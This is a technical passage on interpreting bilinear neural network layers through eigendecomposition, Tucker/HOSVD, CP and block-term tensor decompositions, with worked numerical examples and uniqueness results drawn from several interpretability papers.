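and any interaction that favours all ten verbs equally drops out. The new eigenvectors had more to do with the meaning of the word. One positive direction responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and one negative direction to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest negative direction lowered the score for "swim" when related words had already appeared. Other output words showed the same pattern. Pearce and colleagues suspect that the rest of the model predicts "swim" from simple word associations, and that the bilinear layer cancels these in favour of more specific predictions.

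The top positive eigenvector still mixed two patterns, both from stories set near a pool or other water. It responded to "love to" and to putting on clothes, where "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues expect such mixtures to be common in language models, because most words and contexts are absent from any given passage. They imagine a training set in which every digit occupies just one quarter of the image. A single eigenvector could then hold a separate pattern in each quarter, and the patterns would rarely interfere. They conclude that eigendecomposition alone will not be enough to obtain features with a single meaning.

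The nine comparison verbs were chosen by hand, and a different list would have given different eigenvectors. In the middle layers of a deep model, there is no word or class to define u, so Pearce and colleagues took u from sparse autoencoders in their later study.

### Eigenfilters in convolutional networks

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extends the method to convolutional layers, which are common in image-processing networks and apply the same small filters at every position of an image. In a bilinear convolutional layer, each output channel applies two filters to the same patch and multiplies the results. If the patch is K pixels wide and K pixels high and has n input channels, it can be flattened into a vector X of nK² numbers. The channel's output is then (fᵀX)(gᵀX), where f and g are the two filters flattened in the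 same way, so the algebra for the ordinary bilinear layer applies unchanged. The output direction u assigns a weight to each channel. Each eigenvector has nK² entries, so one can reshape it into a filter, which Oozeer and colleagues call an eigenfilter, and slide it across the image.

They tested this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They simplified IMPALA, an existing network design for agents, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. On the easy versions of four video games, the bilinear network performed as well as the ReLU one, and sometimes better. They then studied an agent that steers a mouse through a maze to find a piece of cheese.

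To choose u, Oozeer and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to detect cheese at one particular position. They trained it on 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without, and it reached about 99% accuracy at several layers. The probe has a weight for every combination of position and channel, but u has weights only for channels. They therefore arranged the probe's weights in a matrix of channels by positions, applied a singular value decomposition, and took u from the strongest component. That component accounted for only 30% of the variation in the probe's weights, and 16 components were needed to reach 90%, so a single u captures a limited part of what the probe measures.

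For this u, the top positive eigenfilter responded to various parts of the maze but most strongly at the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter suppressed the other parts, so two directions of opposite sign again carried out one operation, in this case detecting the cheese. It is less clear how much the agent relies on this layer to locate the cheese. Probes trained on the outputs of the bilinear convolutions alone did much worse, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) between 0 and 69. This suggests that much of the information bypasses the convolutions through the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

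Oozeer and colleagues also removed eigenvectors and let the agent play. In the last fully connected layer, they used the agent's possible actions as output directions. Many eigenvalues were sizeable and one was very large. Keeping just one eigenvector per action preserved a success rate near 100%. This is the stronger of their results because the other eigenvalues were large enough that removing them could have lowered the success rate.

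In a second experiment, on the convolutional layers, the agent recovered its full performance with two eigenfilters per channel. With one, it still solved the mazes but took wrong turns. Each channel is a single product of two filters, and the matrix of such a product has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenfilters keeps the entire layer. The full recovery is therefore not evidence of what the agent learned. Oozeer and colleagues noticed that the individual channels have only two nonzero eigenvalues and concluded that these channels are not an informative choice of u.

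They also report that they struggled to interpret the eigenfilters without data, and that even the images that most activated an eigenvector tended to be uninformative. The decomposition was more useful for breaking down a concept they had already found with a probe, such as the cheese, than for discovering concepts from the weights.

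## Tucker decomposition when no output direction is given

Eigendecomposition requires an output direction u, but in the middle layers of a deep network there is no class or word to define one. A Tucker decomposition finds output and input directions together, using only the layer tensor. Pearce and colleagues tried a simplified version of HOSVD, the standard form of Tucker decomposition, on handwritten digits.

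### The core tensor

A Tucker decomposition rewrites the layer tensor T using a set of output directions uₐ, a set of input directions vₚ and a three-way array C, the core tensor. With the directions as the columns of two matrices U and V,

Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σₚ Σₛ Cₐₚₛ Uₖₐ Vᵢₚ Vⱼₛ

A general three-way tensor needs a separate set of directions for each side. The two input sides of a layer tensor are interchangeable after symmetrising, so one set serves for both. Multiplying by the input x on both of these sides gives the layer's output:

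y = Σₐ uₐ Σₚ Σₛ Cₐₚₛ (vₚᵀx)(vₛᵀx)

Each entry of the core gives how strongly a pair of input directions moves the output along one output direction uₐ. The core can be much smaller than the tensor if a few directions per side are enough. The tensor's multilinear rank lists the smallest number of directions on each side needed to rebuild it exactly. These numbers can differ between sides, unlike the row and column ranks of a matrix. For example, a classifier with ten classes and 512 inputs needs at most ten output directions but may need hundreds of input directions.

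HOSVD computes the directions with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of terms σuqᵀ. The vectors u are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the vectors q, and the singular values σ give the sizes of the terms. Cichocki, Mandic and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications From Two-way to Multiway Component Analysis*. For each side, HOSVD flattens the tensor into a matrix with that side as its rows, takes the SVD and keeps the vectors u as the directions for that side. Projecting the tensor onto all of these directions gives the core. Along each side, the core's slices are orthogonal to each other and their sizes equal that side's singular values, which rank its directions.

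### The shortcut through one flattening

Pearce and colleagues flatten only the output side. They also call this HOSVD, and it has four steps.

1. Write each output's interaction matrix as a row of d² numbers, where d is the number of inputs, and stack the rows. The result is a matrix of outputs by input pairs.
2. Take its SVD. Each term has a singular value σᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a right singular vector with d² entries.
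3. Reshape each right singular vector into a d × d matrix Qᵢ. This matrix is symmetric, because it is a weighted sum of symmetric matrices.
4. Diagonalise each Qᵢ, as for a chosen output direction, and read its eigenvectors.

The layer's output is then y = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢ(xᵀQᵢx). Since σᵢQᵢ is the interaction matrix for the output direction uᵢ, steps 1 to 3 choose u automatically, and step 4 is the eigendecomposition from the previous section.

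A full Tucker decomposition also finds one input basis that all the output directions share. The shortcut keeps the original input coordinates until step 4, then gives each output direction its own eigenvectors. In the terminology of *Era of Big Data Processing* (2014), the shortcut is a Tucker-(1,3) model, in which two of the three sets of directions are the original coordinates. The shortcut has no cross terms within an output direction, but the eigenvectors of different output directions are unrelated. The full decomposition shows which input directions several outputs use, but its core usually contains cross terms between different input directions.

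The shortcut and the full HOSVD also differ in how well they approximate the tensor once small terms are discarded. Keeping the k largest terms of the shortcut gives the closest possible approximation with k output directions. Truncating every side of a full HOSVD usually gives close to the best approximation of its size, but Cichocki and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to be the best.

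### Output directions without the full tensor

The flattened matrix has as many entries as the layer tensor, which is too many for a wide layer. Fortunately, the output directions are also the eigenvectors of a much smaller matrix, the Gram matrix G. Its entry for outputs k and n is the inner product ⟨Qₖ, Qₙ⟩ of their interaction matrices, the sum of the products of matching entries. The eigenvalues of G are the squared singular values. We can compute it directly from the weights:

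G = D · ½[(LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ) + (LRᵀ) ⊙ (RLᵀ)] · Dᵀ

To derive this, let Sₕ = ½(lₕrₕᵀ + rₕlₕᵀ) be the symmetrised matrix of hidden unit h. Output k has the interaction matrix Σₕ DₖₕSₕ, so

⟨Qₖ, Qₙ⟩ = Σₕ Σₘ DₖₕDₙₘ⟨Sₕ, Sₘ⟩

This accounts for the D on the left and the Dᵀ on the right. What remains is the inner product of two hidden units. For outer products, ⟨abᵀ, cdᵀ⟩ = (aᵀc)(bᵀd), and applying this rule to all four combinations gives

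⟨Sₕ, Sₘ⟩ = ¼[(lₕᵀlₘ)(rₕᵀrₘ) + (lₕᵀrₘ)(rₕᵀlₘ) + (rₕᵀlₘ)(lₕᵀrₘ) + (rₕᵀrₘ)(lₕᵀlₘ)]

The first and last terms are equal, and so are the middle two, which leaves

⟨Sₕ, Sₘ⟩ = ½[(lₕᵀlₘ)(rₕᵀrₘ) + (lₕᵀrₘ)(rₕᵀlₘ)]

The (h, m) entry of LLᵀ is lₕᵀlₘ, and likewise for the other products, so this is the formula's middle factor.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same expression without the ½ as one step in comparing two networks. Leaving out the ½ multiplies every singular value by √2 but doesn't change the directions. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use only (LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ), which suits their training loss but can be misleading about a layer's directions. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ · x₂ and another computes x₂ · x₁, with the roles of L and R exchanged, and each feeds its own output, so the two outputs are always equal. The shorter formula gives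 the identity matrix, as if the outputs were unrelated, while the full formula gives [[½, ½], [½, ½]], which has a single output direction.

In a bilinear layer as wide as those of LLaMA-3-8B, with about 14,300 hidden units, the expression in the middle would have about 206 million entries, compared with 69 billion in the tensor. Dooms and Gauderis compute matrices of this kind in blocks to avoid storing them. Once uᵢ is known, its interaction matrix can be computed from L, R and Dᵀuᵢ as before.

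The shared input basis of a full HOSVD is available in the same way. Its directions are the eigenvectors of Σₖ Qₖ², which, with E = DᵀD, equals

¼[Lᵀ(E ⊙ RRᵀ)L + Lᵀ(E ⊙ RLᵀ)R + Rᵀ(E ⊙ LRᵀ)L + Rᵀ(E ⊙ LLᵀ)R]

### A tensor with two slices

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, y₁ = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² and y₂ = 2x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)². Its interaction matrices are

B₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and B₂ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]

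Flattening the tensor gives the rows (2, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 1), whose Gram matrix is [[7, 9], [9, 12]]. The factored formula gives the same Gram matrix from the weights L = R = [[1, 0], [1, 1]] and D = [[1, 1], [2, 1]]. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are about 18.84 and 0.16, so the singular values of the flattened tensor are their square roots, about 4.34 and 0.40.

| | First output direction | Second output direction |
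|---|---|---|
| Direction u | (0.61, 0.80) | (0.80, −0.61) |
| Singular value | 4.34 | 0.40 |
| Interaction matrix σQ | [[3.60, 1.40], [1.40, 1.40]] | [[−0.22, 0.19], [0.19, 0.19]] |
| Its eigenvalues | 4.28 and 0.72 | −0.30 and 0.27 |

The first direction is the weighted sum of outputs with the largest interaction matrix, among those whose weight vector has length 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive the covariance of a polynomial layer's outputs when the inputs are independent Gaussian noise. For a bilinear layer without biases, their result implies that this covariance is 2G. The HOSVD directions are therefore the principal components of the outputs for noise inputs, meaning the directions along which the outputs vary most. Real images and text are far from noise, so the ranking on real inputs can differ.

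In the example, the first direction accounts for 99% of the tensor's squared size. It is close to the average of the two outputs, because B₁ and B₂ are nearly the same matrix. But if we keep only this direction, we lose the difference between the outputs, and y₂ becomes 1.32 times y₁ for every input. For the input (0, 1), the true outputs are 1 and 1, but the truncated layer gives 0.85 and 1.12. For (1, −1), the true outputs are 1 and 2, and the truncated layer gives 1.33 and 1.75.

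This matters if the outputs are class scores, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Moving along (1, 1)/√2 adds the same amount to both scores, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. HOSVD's first direction is within 8 degrees of this one, so it has almost no influence on the prediction. One remedy is to subtract the average interaction matrix from every slice before flattening. In this example, that leaves one output direction, (−1, 1)/√2, whose interaction matrix is that of x₁², the term by which the outputs differ.

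A full HOSVD adds the shared input directions v₁ = (0.90, 0.44) and v₂ = (−0.44, 0.90). The core slice for the first output direction is nearly diagonal, with entries 4.28 and 0.72. The slice for the second output direction is about [[0.01, 0.28], [0.28, −0.04]], so the output along that direction depends almost entirely on the product of the input's components along v₁ and v₂. The shortcut describes the same output with two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs, and these eigenvectors lie about 45 degrees away from v₁ and v₂.

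### Vertical and horizontal strokes in MNIST

Pearce and colleagues applied the shortcut to the MNIST classifier whose eigenvectors they had already examined digit by digit. Each output direction has ten entries, one per digit, and each entry is how much the direction raises or lowers that digit's score.

The most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second also separated vertical from horizontal lines, but mostly in the top half of the image, based on the orientation of the top stroke. Less important directions highlighted parts of digits that seemed meaningful but were harder to describe. A single digit, such as 5 or 6, sometimes dominated a direction.

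It is encouraging that the first two directions have a simple description, since nothing in the method specified that strokes matter. However, the evidence consists of pictures from one model, and Pearce and colleagues chose the descriptions after seeing the pictures. They found the results "not particularly more interpretable" than those from decomposing by digit. They expect the technique to become more useful, and to require more computation, as the number of classes grows.

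This conclusion is unsurprising for a classifier, whose output axes already have names. HOSVD replaces these ten meaningful axes with ten mixtures of them, ordered by size. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues said the advantage of choosing u by hand is that one can pick a direction whose meaning is known. HOSVD is more attractive in a hidden layer without meaningful axes, but Pearce and colleagues did not test it there.

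### Rotations that the core can undo

The central weakness of the method is that many sets of directions describe the same tensor equally well. Suppose we replace U by UM, where M is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. If we also multiply the output side of the core by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel, because UMM⁻¹ = U. The same is true of V. Here are three exact Tucker decompositions of the example tensor:

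| Output directions | Input directions | Core slices |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and [[3, 1], [1, 1]] |
| (0.61, 0.80) and (0.80, −0.61) | (0.90, 0.44) and (−0.44, 0.90) | [[4.28, 0.00], [0.00, 0.72]] and [[0.01, 0.28], [0.28, −0.04]] |
| (1, 2) and (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] |

The first row is the tensor itself in its original coordinates, and the second is the HOSVD. The third has the two features that the layer squares, x₁ and x₁ + x₂, as its input directions. HOSVD cannot return these, because they are 45 degrees apart and it only returns orthogonal directions. (A CP decomposition can recover them from the tensor.)

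*Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023) describes this ambiguity as undesirable because it makes the result hard to explain, and presents orthogonality as the usual remedy. Orthogonality alone is not enough, since a rotated set of orthogonal directions is still orthogonal. HOSVD also requires the slices of the core to be orthogonal and sorts them by size. Even then, the directions are unique (up to sign) only if the singular values are distinct, as *Smooth tensor decomposition with application to ambulatory blood pressure monitoring data* (2025) notes for a medical application. These conditions make the directions reproducible but don't take into account what the network does with them.

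The ranking of output directions by size also depends on the scale of each output. In a hidden layer, training could have set that scale differently, because doubling y₁ and halving the next layer's weights on y₁ leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, doubling y₁ turns the dominant output direction from 53 to 33 degrees above the y₁ axis.

Other conditions could select the axes instead. *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* (2014) notes that suitable constraints on the core or on the directions can make a Tucker decomposition unique. Cichocki and colleagues list sparsity, non-negativity, smoothness and statistical independence as options, and one can impose different conditions on different sides. Choosing any of these means assuming something about what features look like. Sharkey considered any choice of basis for a linear map somewhat arbitrary, but preferred directions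 whose activations are statistically independent, because few of them tend to be active at once. Finding these directions requires data, however, which gives up the main advantage of working from the weights.

### When the subspace is still informative

Rotating the axes does not change the space they span, so Cichocki and colleagues recommend Tucker for compressing a tensor or finding its subspaces, and CP for finding components that are easy to interpret.

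In one of their experiments, they mixed a sine wave and a growing oscillation into five noisy recordings. Each signal entered the recordings in its own fixed proportions, which form a vector of five numbers. They arranged the recordings as a three-way tensor and tried to recover the two vectors from it. The Tucker decomposition correctly found the plane that contains both vectors but could not find the vectors themselves, so it would have been wrong to read its axes as the two signals.

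For a layer tensor, the subspaces support two claims that hold for every possible input. If a vector w is orthogonal to all the input directions, then Qₖw = 0 for every output k, and

(x + w)ᵀQₖ(x + w) = xᵀQₖx

so the layer ignores w completely. Similarly, its output always stays within the span of the output directions. If a layer with 512 inputs needs only 20 input directions, we know that it ignores the other 492 dimensions, whatever basis we choose for the 20. When the remaining singular values are small but not zero, the claims hold only approximately, and a large enough input can break them.

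A subspace can also help find structure that has no natural axes. Dooms and Gauderis trained a bilinear autoencoder on activations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They used the autoencoder's weights to group latents that interact, and an eigendecomposition to find the three most important input dimensions for each group. Activations projected into one of these spaces formed a circle for the first digits of a year, and those projected into another formed a triangle of different senses of "new". No single axis would be the feature in either case. They displayed the most interesting of about 50 candidates, roughly half of which had some nonlinear structure. They chose the spaces using the weights, but needed activations to train the autoencoder and to see the shapes.

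All of this requires the subspace to be smaller than the full space. In the two-slice example, the input directions span the whole plane, so the subspace carries no information. A layer with more features than dimensions can have the same problem, because its features may span the full space even if each input activates only a few. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) studied a three-layer classifier of house-number digits. They found that no layer was low-rank when factored separately, and that low-rank structure appeared only when they applied a hierarchical form of SVD to all the layers together.

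## CP and block-term decomposition for features that are not orthogonal

Unlike eigendecomposition and HOSVD, a CP decomposition can return directions that are not orthogonal. It writes the layer tensor as a sum of terms, each made of one output vector and two input vectors:

Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Uₖₕ Aᵢₕ Bⱼₕ

The vectors uₕ, aₕ and bₕ of term h are the h-th columns of U, A and B. The term adds uₕ(aₕᵀx)(bₕᵀx) to the layer's output. When aₕ = bₕ, this becomes uₕ(aₕᵀx)², which depends on the input along only one direction. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that reproduces it exactly.

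*Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) describes CP as a standard tool in signal processing for splitting a recorded mixture into its sources. CP can work even when there are more sources than sensors, which resembles superposition.

### Hidden units as CP terms

A bilinear layer is already in CP form. Before symmetrisation, its tensor has entries Σₕ DₖₕLₕᵢRₕⱼ, with one term per hidden unit. Term h has column h of D as its output vector, and lₕ and rₕ as its input vectors. Riggs, in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, gives this form as the official reason for storing a layer as three matrices, which are much smaller than the full tensor.

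Training therefore already produces a CP decomposition. If that decomposition is unique, a factoring algorithm can only recover the same hidden units, possibly in a different order and at a different scale. If those units are polysemantic, the terms of the decomposition are too.

Searching for a decomposition can still be useful when the layer has more hidden units than its function needs. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose hidden units raise a weighted sum of inputs to a fixed power. It proves that after a superfluous unit is added to any hidden layer, infinitely many settings of the weights compute the same function. The stored units are then an arbitrary choice, but a shorter decomposition of the same tensor may be unique. One can also accept a small error to get far fewer terms, or group the terms into larger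 blocks.

The two-slice example from the previous section shows the case of a superfluous unit. Multiplied out, its outputs are

y₁ = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and y₂ = 3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

Training could have produced this layer with three hidden units that compute x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and with D = [[2, 2, 1], [3, 2, 1]]. These weights don't show that x₁ + x₂ is a feature or that two squares are enough to compute the layer.

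### Recovering the directions from two slices

The interaction matrices of the example are B₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and B₂ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]. The eigenvectors of B₁ lie at about 32 and 122 degrees to the x₁ axis, whereas the features x₁ and x₁ + x₂ lie at 0 and 45 degrees. However, one can find the features by using both matrices together:

B₂B₁⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [0, 1]]

This matrix is not symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. They are the two features, (1, 0) with eigenvalue 2 and (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1.

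To see why, put the features in the rows of W = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. Every output uses the same features and differs only in how it weights them, so

B₁ = Wᵀ diag(1, 1) W and B₂ = Wᵀ diag(2, 1) W

Borsoi and colleagues describe CP in general as a joint factoring of this kind, in which all slices of the tensor share their factors. When we multiply B₂ by the inverse of B₁, the inner copies of W cancel:

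B₂B₁⁻¹ = Wᵀ diag(2, 1) W · W⁻¹ diag(1, 1)⁻¹ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ = Wᵀ diag(2, 1) (Wᵀ)⁻¹

This is an eigendecomposition whose eigenvectors are the features and whose eigenvalues are the ratios of the features' weights in the two outputs. One matrix alone doesn't determine the features, because they can be rotated without changing it, so a second matrix that weights them differently is needed to rule out those rotations.

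The procedure, called simultaneous diagonalisation, takes four steps for a layer with many outputs.

1. Form two random weighted sums of the interaction matrices, M₁ and M₂.
2. Compute M₂M₁⁻¹. If the features span fewer dimensions than the input has, first restrict both matrices to the subspace they span.
3. Take the eigenvectors as the input vectors w₁, w₂ and so on.
4. Find the output vectors by solving the linear equations Qₖ = Σₕ Uₖₕwₕwₕᵀ.

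In the example, step 4 gives the output vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1). The order of multiplication in step 2 matters because the eigenvectors of B₁⁻¹B₂, (1, −1) and (0, 1), are not the features. Each is orthogonal to one feature, so as an input it activates only the other.

The method fails if two features have parallel output vectors. Their weights then have the same ratio in every pair of mixtures, so their eigenvalues coincide, and any direction in the plane they span is an eigenvector. It also fails if there are more features than input dimensions. Suppose we add x₂² to y₁ and leave y₂ alone, so that the layer squares three directions, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The matrix then becomes

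[[3, 1], [1, 1]] · [[2, 1], [1, 2]]⁻¹ = ⅓[[5, −1], [1, 1]]

and its eigenvectors lie at 15 and 75 degrees. None of the three features is among them. Nor is this a numerical failure, because a layer that squares only the directions at 15 and 75 degrees, with suitable output weights, computes exactly the same outputs. The tensor contains no trace of the three original directions.

The eigenvalues can also be complex. For y₁ = x₁² − x₂² and y₂ = 2x₁x₂, the matrix B₂B₁⁻¹ is a rotation by 90 degrees, which has no real eigenvectors. Reproducing this layer with real squares requires at least three, such as x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)². Borsoi and colleagues note that real tensors of a given size can have several typical ranks, whereas almost all complex tensors of that size have the same rank.

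With 512 inputs, simultaneous diagonalisation can therefore separate at most 512 squared features. It handles features that overlap, but not superposition.

### How many terms the tensor can determine

A decomposition can be unique even when this algorithm cannot find it. The best-known test is due to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. (The ordinary rank requires only one such set.) Kruskal's theorem says that a CP decomposition with R terms is unique if

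R ≤ (k_U + k_A + k_B − 2) / 2

In the two-slice example, all three k-ranks are 2, so the right-hand side is 2 and the two-term decomposition is unique. With three terms, the k-ranks are still 2, so the condition fails.

Computing a k-rank exactly requires checking a huge number of column sets. But for almost all matrices it equals the smaller of the two dimensions, and results that assume this are called generic. In a layer of squared units with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and more than 512 units, all three k-ranks are generically 512, so Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness for up to (3 · 512 − 2)/2 = 767 terms. A feed-forward layer usually has about four times as many hidden units as inputs, which would be 2,048 here, more than the theorem covers.

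Later results narrow the gap. The layer tensor has symmetric slices, and for such tensors Domanov and De Lathauwer prove a generic bound that raises the limit to 979 terms at this size. They also show that up to 130,816 terms are generically unique, but this result requires at least as many outputs as terms. A layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 squared units and 2,048 outputs would meet that condition. Projecting a 512-dimensional output onto a vocabulary of 50,000 words would not help, because the output vectors would still span only 512 dimensions.

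A decomposition that fails these conditions can still be unique. Borsoi and colleagues report that for tensors without symmetry, CP is generically unique almost up to the rank of a typical tensor, which is about 87,000 terms when all three sides have length 512. For the symmetric case, we can count parameters. The layer tensor has 512 · 131,328 distinct entries and each squared term has 1,023 free parameters, so there are enough entries to determine about 65,700 terms. This count doesn't prove uniqueness, but it suggests that the tensor can determine 2,048 terms. Finding them is the harder problem at this size. Usevich and colleagues choose a Kruskal-type bound over stronger results because standard polynomial-time algorithms can recover the weights within it.

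A uniqueness result for generic weights also guarantees little about a trained network. The result can fail on a set of weights that random sampling would never hit, but training does not sample at random. It can produce duplicate units, unused units and low-rank matrices, all of which fall in or near that set. Being near the set is already a problem in practice, because if two different decompositions reproduce the tensor almost equally well, a small approximation error can decide which one an algorithm returns.

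### What is proved about deep polynomial networks

Usevich and colleagues extend the theory from one layer to many. A network W₂(W₁x)ʳ, where the power applies to each entry, corresponds to a CP decomposition in which all the input vectors of a term are equal. The weights are therefore unique, up to order and scaling, exactly when that decomposition is. Their condition for d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs is

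r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1)

For squares and a width of 512 this again gives 767 units. Guaranteeing 2,048 units would take eighth powers.

For deeper networks they prove a "localisation theorem". The whole network is identifiable if every pair of successive layers is identifiable when its number of inputs is reduced to the narrowest width that occurs before it. It follows that a network of squared units is identifiable if its layers never get wider and it has at least two outputs. The result also holds with biases. This guarantee does not cover a transformer's feed-forward layer, which widens and then narrows. The theorems also do not cover skip connections, attention or bilinear units with l ≠ r.

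"Identifiable" has a limited meaning here. The theorem shows that, for almost all weights, only finitely many essentially different settings compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that there is just one, but have not proved it. They also give a counterexample for particular weights. Consider the outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)²

One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference of the results, and squares those. Another squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, combines the results into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares those, and obtains the second output from

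(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)²

Both networks compute the same function. Every pair of successive layers in each network is unique when taken alone, but the first-layer features of one network are at 45 degrees to those of the other. For these weights, no analysis of the input–output function could determine which pair of features is the real one.

### Products of two directions and the LL1 form

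These results concern squared units, while a unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two different weighted sums. Symmetrising such a unit turns it into two squares:

(lᵀx)(rᵀx) = ¼((l + r)ᵀx)² − ¼((l − r)ᵀx)²

Both squares feed the same output vector. This is the situation in which simultaneous diagonalisation breaks down, and the ambiguity is real. For any nonzero number c,

(lᵀx)(rᵀx) = ¼((cl + r/c)ᵀx)² − ¼((cl − r/c)ᵀx)²

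so x₁x₂ is a difference of squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, but also of 2x₁ + ½x₂ and 2x₁ − ½x₂. Kruskal's condition can never hold for such a pair. Parallel output vectors make k_U equal to 1, and since the other two k-ranks are at most R, the right-hand side is at most R − ½.

The remedy is to keep the pair together. A block-term decomposition of the LL1 type gives each term one output vector and a whole interaction matrix of low rank:

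y = Σₕ uₕ(xᵀEₕx), where Eₕ has rank Lₕ

When every Lₕ equals 1, the LL1 decomposition is a CP decomposition into squares. A bilinear unit with l ≠ r is a single term with L = 2. The simplified HOSVD of Pearce and colleagues has the same form but, unlike LL1, requires orthogonal output vectors and doesn't limit the rank of the matrices.

Logan Riggs, who trains language models built from bilinear layers, prefers LL1 to both CP and Tucker for interpretability. Riggs argues that components that write to the same output direction belong together, however many input directions they involve. This is a judgement about what makes a good explanation. Riggs also reports struggling to find any decomposition whose parts have clear meanings.

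LL1 decompositions have their own uniqueness theorems. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) notes that such decompositions are natural for separating mixed signals and often have better uniqueness properties than CP. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, restate the basic theorem that an LL1 decomposition is unique if no two output vectors are parallel and the input directions of all the blocks are linearly independent. One can then compute it by simultaneous diagonalisation, and each block's rank is the number of times its eigenvalue repeats.

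Here is a small example with three inputs:

y₁ = 2x₁x₂ + (x₁ + x₃)² and y₂ = 2x₁x₂ + 2(x₁ + x₃)²

The interaction matrices are B₁ = [[1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 1]] and B₂ = [[2, 1, 2], [1, 0, 0], [2, 0, 2]], which gives

B₂B₁⁻¹ = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 2]]

The eigenvalue 2 occurs once, with eigenvector (1, 0, 1), which is the feature x₁ + x₃. The eigenvalue 1 occurs twice, and its eigenvectors span the plane of x₁ and x₂. The method identifies one squared direction and one block of rank 2, and it does not need the number or sizes of the blocks as input.

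Within that block, the eigenvectors of E are only a convention, as before. But a block that comes from a single bilinear unit has more structure. Its matrix has one positive eigenvalue λ₊ and one negative eigenvalue λ₋, and a quadratic polynomial of this kind factors into two linear ones in only one way, apart from order and scaling. The factors are

l = √λ₊ v₊ + √|λ₋| v₋ and r = √λ₊ v₊ − √|λ₋| v₋

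For x₁x₂, these formulas give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two inputs that the unit multiplies, whereas eigendecomposition gave their sum and difference. If the eigenvalues have the same sign or the rank is 3 or more, no such factoring exists and only the subspace is meaningful.

The uniqueness guarantees cover far fewer hidden units than a typical layer has. With 512 inputs, the basic theorem covers at most 256 blocks of rank 2, because 256 such blocks fill all 512 dimensions. Domanov and De Lathauwer also give a Kruskal-type theorem for blocks of equal rank. Applied to a generic bilinear layer with 512 inputs and outputs, it allows up to 510 hidden units, about a quarter of the usual 2,048. Their newer results show that uniqueness can hold far beyond what older theorems guarantee. For an 8 × 8 × 50 tensor made of rank-one terms and one block of rank 2, the older theorems establish uniqueness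 for up to 8 terms and the newer ones for up to 48. That result is for tensors without symmetry, so it does not automatically apply to the layer tensor.

### Fitting by alternating least squares

When the exact methods do not apply, the usual approach is alternating least squares. The squared error of a CP decomposition is a complicated function of all its vectors together, but if we fix two of the three matrices U, A and B, finding the best third matrix is an ordinary linear least-squares problem. *Data-Driven Tensor Decomposition Identification of Homogeneous Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (Mao, Pickard and Chen, 2026) uses this approach to learn the CP factors of a polynomial system from measurements of its behaviour over time. We know a layer's weights exactly, so we can fit the tensor directly.

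1. Choose the number of terms R, and start with random vectors or with some of the layer's hidden units.
2. Fix A and B, and set U = Y[(AᵀA) ⊙ (BᵀB)]⁻¹. Column h of Y is ½D(Laₕ ⊙ Rbₕ + Lbₕ ⊙ Raₕ), with L and R here the layer's weight matrices.
3. Fix U and B, and set A = P[(UᵀU) ⊙ (BᵀB)]⁻¹. Column h of P is the interaction matrix for the output direction uₕ, multiplied by bₕ.
4. Update B in the same way, with A and B exchanged.
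5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error stops falling.
6. Start again from other vectors, and trust only the terms that keep coming back.

None of these steps builds the full tensor. When aₕ = bₕ, the column of Y in step 2 is simply the layer's output for the input aₕ, so the fitting runs the layer, but on its own candidate directions and never on data. In the two-slice example, suppose we have already found (1, 0) and (1, 1). The layer's outputs for these two inputs are (2, 3) and (5, 6), the matrix in brackets is [[1, 1], [1, 4]], and step 2 gives

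U = [[2, 5], [3, 6]] · [[1, 1], [1, 4]]⁻¹ = [[1, 1], [2, 1]]

Its columns are the correct output vectors, (1, 2) and (1, 1).

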